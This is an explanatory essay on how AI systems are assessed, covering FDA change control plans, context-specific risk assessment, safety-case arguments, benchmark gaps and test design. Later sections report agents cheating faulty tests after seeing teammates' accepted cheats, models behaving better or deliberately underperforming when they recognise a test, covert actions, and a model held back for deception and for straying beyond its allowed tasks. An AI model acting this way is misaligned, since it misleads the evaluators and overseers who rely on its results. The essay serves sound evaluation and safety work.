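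A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. Repeating the review for every retrained network would be slow, so in December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve *predetermined change control plans*. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan for AI software describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

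A manufacturer that wants its eye-screening program to support a second camera might submit a plan to the FDA. The plan would specify how many photographs from the new camera the manufacturer will test, from which patients, and how accurate the program must be. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the change without another submission, provided that the program passes. The approval does not cover the change if the program fails, nor does it cover detecting a different disease. This arrangement replaces repeated review with a test that the manufacturer must define before it knows the result, which makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

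EU and US rules differ in how far they bind the people who use the product. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a hospital that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions. In the United States, doctors can generally use an authorised device outside its labelled conditions if they judge that it will help a patient, because the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. A doctor who uses a retinopathy program on a pregnant patient may be acting lawfully, but the trial behind the program's authorisation does not support that use.

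## General-purpose models with open-ended uses

The FDA could specify which patients and which camera IDx-DR could be used with because the program does one job. The developer of a large language model can't write a label like that. One customer builds a chatbot for pharmacists on the model, another uses it to rank job applicants, a third lets it edit a payment system's code, and millions of people ask it about anything they like. If every claim about an AI system must state its conditions (step 5), it is unclear what the developer can claim at all.

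### Aircraft types and vehicles in general

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, thinks the developer should not try to make one claim for every use. Khlaaf starts from the way safety engineers assess risk. They list hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, and rate each one by its probability and severity, both of which depend on the use. A language model that gives ten times the right dose of a heart medicine does little harm in a crime novel, but it could kill somebody if a pharmacist relies on it. Without stated operating conditions, the list of hazards is endless, which is why Khlaaf calls the evaluation of general models "intractable".

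Khlaaf compares the problem with aviation. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody issues a general vehicle certificate that covers a glider, a bus and a submarine. She considers it unproductive to assume that somebody must first work out how to evaluate a general model for all conceivable tasks. Whoever deploys the model should instead assess each intended use separately.

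To describe a use, she extends the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars, to AI in general. Her version has five categories, which the table applies to the pharmacists' chatbot.

| Category | What it covers | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Health: answering questions about medicines |
| Users and agents | Everybody involved, including those whose data the system uses | Pharmacists, their patients, and whoever reviews the answers |
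| Vector | The parts of the system through which harm can arise or spread | An outdated list of medicines, the model, the screen that shows the answer |
| Protected characteristics | Age, sex, disability, pregnancy, language and so on | Pregnant patients, and patients who speak little English |
| Assets | Things of value to the organisation | Patient records and staff time |

An assessor has to go through every category, even those that seem to carry no risk. Khlaaf particularly wants more detail than developers usually give about the people involved. She considers "a human reviews the output" too vague and lists nine roles that person might have, including correcting mistakes, bearing responsibility and slowing the process down. She also lists 17 fields of application. The fields and roles alone make 153 combinations, but a pharmacy chain, for example, only has to assess the ones that apply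 to it.

Khlaaf argues that *alignment*, meaning that a model's goals and behaviour match human values, is a requirement and should not be confused with safety. A developer therefore cannot use it to assure customers that a model will behave well in any use. Safety engineers ask what harm a system could do, including harm from working exactly as somebody intended. For example, a program that ranks job applicants just as the managers asked may still shut out people with disabilities.

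The aviation comparison is imperfect because regulators also certify engines, and manufacturers fit the same engine to different aircraft. The engine's certificate states its limits, and the aircraft's maker still has to show that the engine works in that aircraft. A general-purpose model is more like an engine than an aircraft, so it could be worth assessing the model separately. But this is harder for a language model, because its developer has no short list of what it must do. An engine maker knows what the engine must do and can measure its thrust on a test stand, whichever aircraft will use it.

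### Conditions written by the customer

If each use needs its own assessment, most of the work falls on the organisations that build products on the model, and many of them are poorly equipped for it. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 19 people who build such products, whose evaluation practices started with "vibe checks", informal judgements of whether the answers seem right. Some teams collected systematic results but couldn't use them to improve the product, because they couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from the instructions, the documents the product had looked up, or the model itself. Even at Microsoft, which has plenty of expertise, only about 36% of teams had proper ways to evaluate products that use language models, according to a study the paper cites.

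*Context specification* is meant to help such organisations decide what to test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that, before choosing any tests, an organisation talk to the people who will use a system, be accountable for it or be affected by it, and record what matters to them in a document called a Context Brief. The paper's example is a publicly owned rail operator considering a program to screen applicants for the job of rail operations controller. The program ranks the applicants, and recruiters can ask a chatbot about them.

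People at the rail operator might want to know whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether recruiters will lose their own skills, and whether frontline workers will get the blame for its mistakes. The brief links each worry to something evaluators can observe, and sets out how the tool could influence decisions. A recruiter under time pressure may read only the top few applications, so a small error in the ranking could lose somebody the job. Evaluators can check the ranking on old applications in an office, but they have to watch recruiters at work to find out how far down the list they read. The brief doesn't contain final measurements or pass marks, and the rail operator is only an example of how an organisation might use such a brief.

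Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, get closer to a test plan. They ask evaluators to declare an *operating environment* and an *operational envelope* before testing. The environment is the set of assumptions about who will use the system and how, and the envelope is the range of behaviour that counts as acceptable in that environment. They want to prevent, for example, a claim that a system has the "fewest instances" of bias and invented facts in patient care when nearly all the tests were about electronic medical records.

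One example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. The rule that it must not increase the risk of transmission is too vague to check, so experts break it into criteria that a reviewer can mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". These include asking whether somebody has had the vaccine if the chatbot doesn't know, declining questions about other diseases, and explaining how measles spreads in any answer about public transport. The experts weight each criterion by how much harm a failure would do, and measure coverage as the weighted share of criteria tested.

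Suppose the weights are 10 for asking about vaccination, 4 for the transport answers, 3 for declining other subjects and 1 for asking the person's name. A test of everything except vaccination would try three of the four criteria but cover only 8/18, or 44%, of the envelope. Weighting is a useful correction, but even 100% coverage only means that evaluators tried every criterion, perhaps once each, so it gives no failure rate. The criteria can also leave out what matters, just as a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. A chatbot that explained how measles spreads and then told a feverish man which bus to take would pass the transport criterion, even though he might infect other passengers.

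The rule about other diseases matters most to the argument about stating conditions, because it gives a general-purpose model a definite task. The health agency has written the conditions of use that the model's developer could not supply, and testers can now base their questions on them.

The agency would still depend on the developer for any information about how the model works internally. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, consider engineers who put closed general-purpose models into products such as clinical assistants and programs that explain an autonomous car's decisions as it drives. Established assurance methods assume a particular context and cannot always handle the complexity of how these models are made. The paper builds on the safety argument of Habli and colleagues, and covers what these engineers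 can do in their own setting and what they need to consider about the model they buy.

### Testing what a model is able to do

Developers of the most advanced models often test for dangers that don't depend on a particular product. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "upstream" safety, which includes whether a model could escape human control or tell somebody how to make a bomb. "Downstream" safety is the traditional kind, which engineers assess in a context of use.

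The case for upstream testing is that a model's overall failure rate can't be higher than its rate under the worst conditions. If a developer could show that a model gives dangerous help at most once in a million requests under those conditions, nobody would need to know how common the conditions are. Showing that the model lacks the ability to give such help would be better still, because the rate would then be zero in every use.

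Safety researchers call this an *inability* argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts it with a *control* argument, that safeguards will prevent harm the model could otherwise cause, and a *trustworthiness* argument, that the model will not cause harm even though it could. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a pattern for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

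If a model fails to carry out an attack in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring the ability out. Researchers call bringing out a model's abilities *elicitation*. Testers refine their instructions, give the model tools such as a web browser and a place to run code, and allow it plenty of computing time. They may also train the model further on similar tasks, or train it to stop refusing.

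Testers also have to make many attempts. Suppose a model can break into a certain type of system in 2% of attempts. Testers who try ten times have an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries 500 times is almost certain to get in. If all ten of the testers' attempts fail, a report that the model "could not do it" would be true only of those ten attempts.

Testers can easily set the limits of a test too low. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the research group Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra allowed the models so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human tester in a hurry could make the same mistake when testing for a dangerous ability, and wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

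Even a thorough test of this kind assumes several things about the world outside the laboratory.

| The test assumes that | The conclusion could be wrong if |
|---|---|
| No attacker has more skill, time or money than the testers | A well-funded group succeeds where the testers failed |
| The available tools stay the same | Somebody publishes better software for running the model as an agent |
| The model stays the same | Attackers obtain the model's numbers and retrain it |
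| The test tasks resemble the real harm | The model fails an artificial puzzle but can help with a real attack |
| The model does its best | It performs worse than it could when it recognises a test |

These assumptions about future tools and attackers are also conditions. They describe the strongest attacker instead of the ordinary user, so the list is much shorter than a list of every use. A developer can write the list down and revise it when better tools appear. *Safety Cases* (2024) described the limitations of such tests as not well understood, and the assumptions are still hard to check in advance.

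A developer can no longer use an inability argument once a model has the ability. Claude found and patched bugs in widely used software libraries during Anthropic's verification project, so Anthropic could hardly claim that its leading models cannot find flaws in software. Developers must instead argue that such abilities are controlled or that the model can be trusted with them. Both arguments depend on the conditions of use, because control arguments hold only where the safeguards are switched on, and trustworthiness arguments only where the model behaves as it did in the tests.

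OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and competing models on computer tasks that it had chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and Astra caused the fewest bad outcomes. For a fair comparison, OpenAI ran all the models with the same generic software and without the extra protections it normally provides, such as an automatic review of actions. Astra did better still with its default protections on. The results without those protections are the right ones for comparing models, but customers can't use them to judge how often the finished product will misbehave.

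Worst-case tests also barely address the pharmacists' main worry. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose causes harm because it lacks an ability, and evidence that it can't build a bomb doesn't address that. I think Khlaaf is right that claims that a model will do a job properly need a description of the job. Her argument is less convincing for a short list of catastrophic abilities, which a developer can test for without knowing what customers will build. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading developers, although a safety case by definition concerns a given context. Developers would need to state whether each case supports a claim that the model will do a job properly or a claim that it lacks a catastrophic ability.

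### Level on an index, apart at work

Epoch's results suggest that customers can't choose a model by its benchmark scores and skip most of their own testing, because general ability doesn't carry over evenly to every task. The group combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167.

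Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and marks the results by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. Fable, for example, produced a cluttered chart despite having many samples of Epoch's style to follow. Epoch has dropped a simpler charting task from the evaluation because Fable usually gets it right at the first attempt and Epoch has partly automated it.

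A month later, Epoch tested the next versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index with roughly equal scores, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable.

Another employer might see the opposite gap. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering. SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Both rankings can be correct for the tasks they are based on. A law firm would learn more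 from the results on legal tasks alone, and still more from testing the models on a few dozen of its own files.

### Agents that cheat in company

The results from Epoch and SemiAnalysis differ because the tasks differ. A model can also behave differently on the same task when only its surroundings change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents.

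*Reward hacking* means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid gave agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the fault. Writing code to get past the faulty test counted as cheating, and the agents' instructions forbade it.

In some experiments, the agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. The table gives results from several of the experiments.

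| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, after reading that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat in the record, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat in the record that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

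One sentence about how the marking worked was enough to make cheating common among agents working alone. Fewer agents cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat labelled as rejected, but about a third still did. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission, and that the teammate's code also shows agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. The large difference the label made supports the first explanation, while the cheating that continued after a rejection fits the second better.

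The effect also varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, cheating rose from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. If those cases were independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.6% on its cheating rate. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. He also cites other researchers who found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A customer therefore can't assume that the models will rank the same way in another setting.

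Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. We don't know how often agents in ordinary use come across an accepted cheat. If they saw one in one task out of ten and only honest work in the rest, cheating rates of 94% and 4% respectively would give an overall rate of 13%. Cheating also did not always spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

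An evaluator who tested agents one at a time would have reported a rate of 7%, but a company running the same agents in teams could have seen a rate many times higher. Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see other agents' marked work, which is sensible now that the problem is known. Before it was found, a customer writing a Context Brief might well have listed the programming language and team size but not the labels in a shared file. A tester searching for the worst case would also have had to think of the labels. With a general-purpose model, there are many more such details that nobody has thought of, which is a reason to keep records after release even when the tests went well.

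### Models that recognise a test

Testing is harder when a model can tell a test from real use. All the tests then share a feature that real use lacks, and the model may behave differently because of it.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a language model could learn a similar pattern without anybody intending it. Its training may include many artificial scenarios in which good behaviour earns a reward, so it may learn to behave well in scenarios that look artificial. Its test results could then mislead even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

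The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose it breaks a rule in 0.1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its measured failure rate is

(0.8 × 0.1%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 1.08%

In real use, the rate will be close to 5% if the model rarely mistakes a real user for a tester. If it recognises every test, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. Running a million more tests would make that measurement more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%. Reweighting the results doesn't help either, because the evaluator has no results from tests that the model mistook for real use.

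By 2025, models could recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, while people reached 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models had been asked to look for tests, so the study doesn't show whether they usually recognise tests without being asked, or whether they act on it when they do.

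In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased these mentions and more common when they reduced them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model recognising the tests, and that part might be absent when customers use the model.

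Tests of dangerous abilities can also mislead if the model recognises them. A model that did badly on purpose whenever it noticed a test could lead testers to wrongly conclude that it is safe because it lacks those abilities. Training it further on the task makes this harder to keep up, because the training rewards success, but the testers can't be certain that they have found the limit of its ability.

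Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests and working files. They can also compare test results with what happens after release. If the two agree, that is good evidence about common failures, but it comes too late for a failure so serious that it must not happen even once.

### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model planned for release in October, because of test results (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

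OpenAI could make this decision without a list of everything customers would do with the model. If a model deceives its users in one realistic setting, the developer has a reason to hold it back, even without knowing how common that setting is. To justify a release, however, the developer needs evidence about all the settings that matter. Khlaaf's argument is about justifying a release, so OpenAI's decision to shelve one doesn't refute it. The decision does show that tests of a general model can be useful before anybody has settled on a use.

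OpenAI set the standard that the model failed, and it loses money when it delays a product, so it had more reason to overlook a bad result than to invent one. That makes the failure easier to believe than a pass would have been. The failure also shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. When OpenAI released the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, it described the model as its best aligned so far.

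OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks and came first on SemiAnalysis's tasks. A company that wants to use the model for its own work still has to find out which result is the better guide to how the model will perform on that work.
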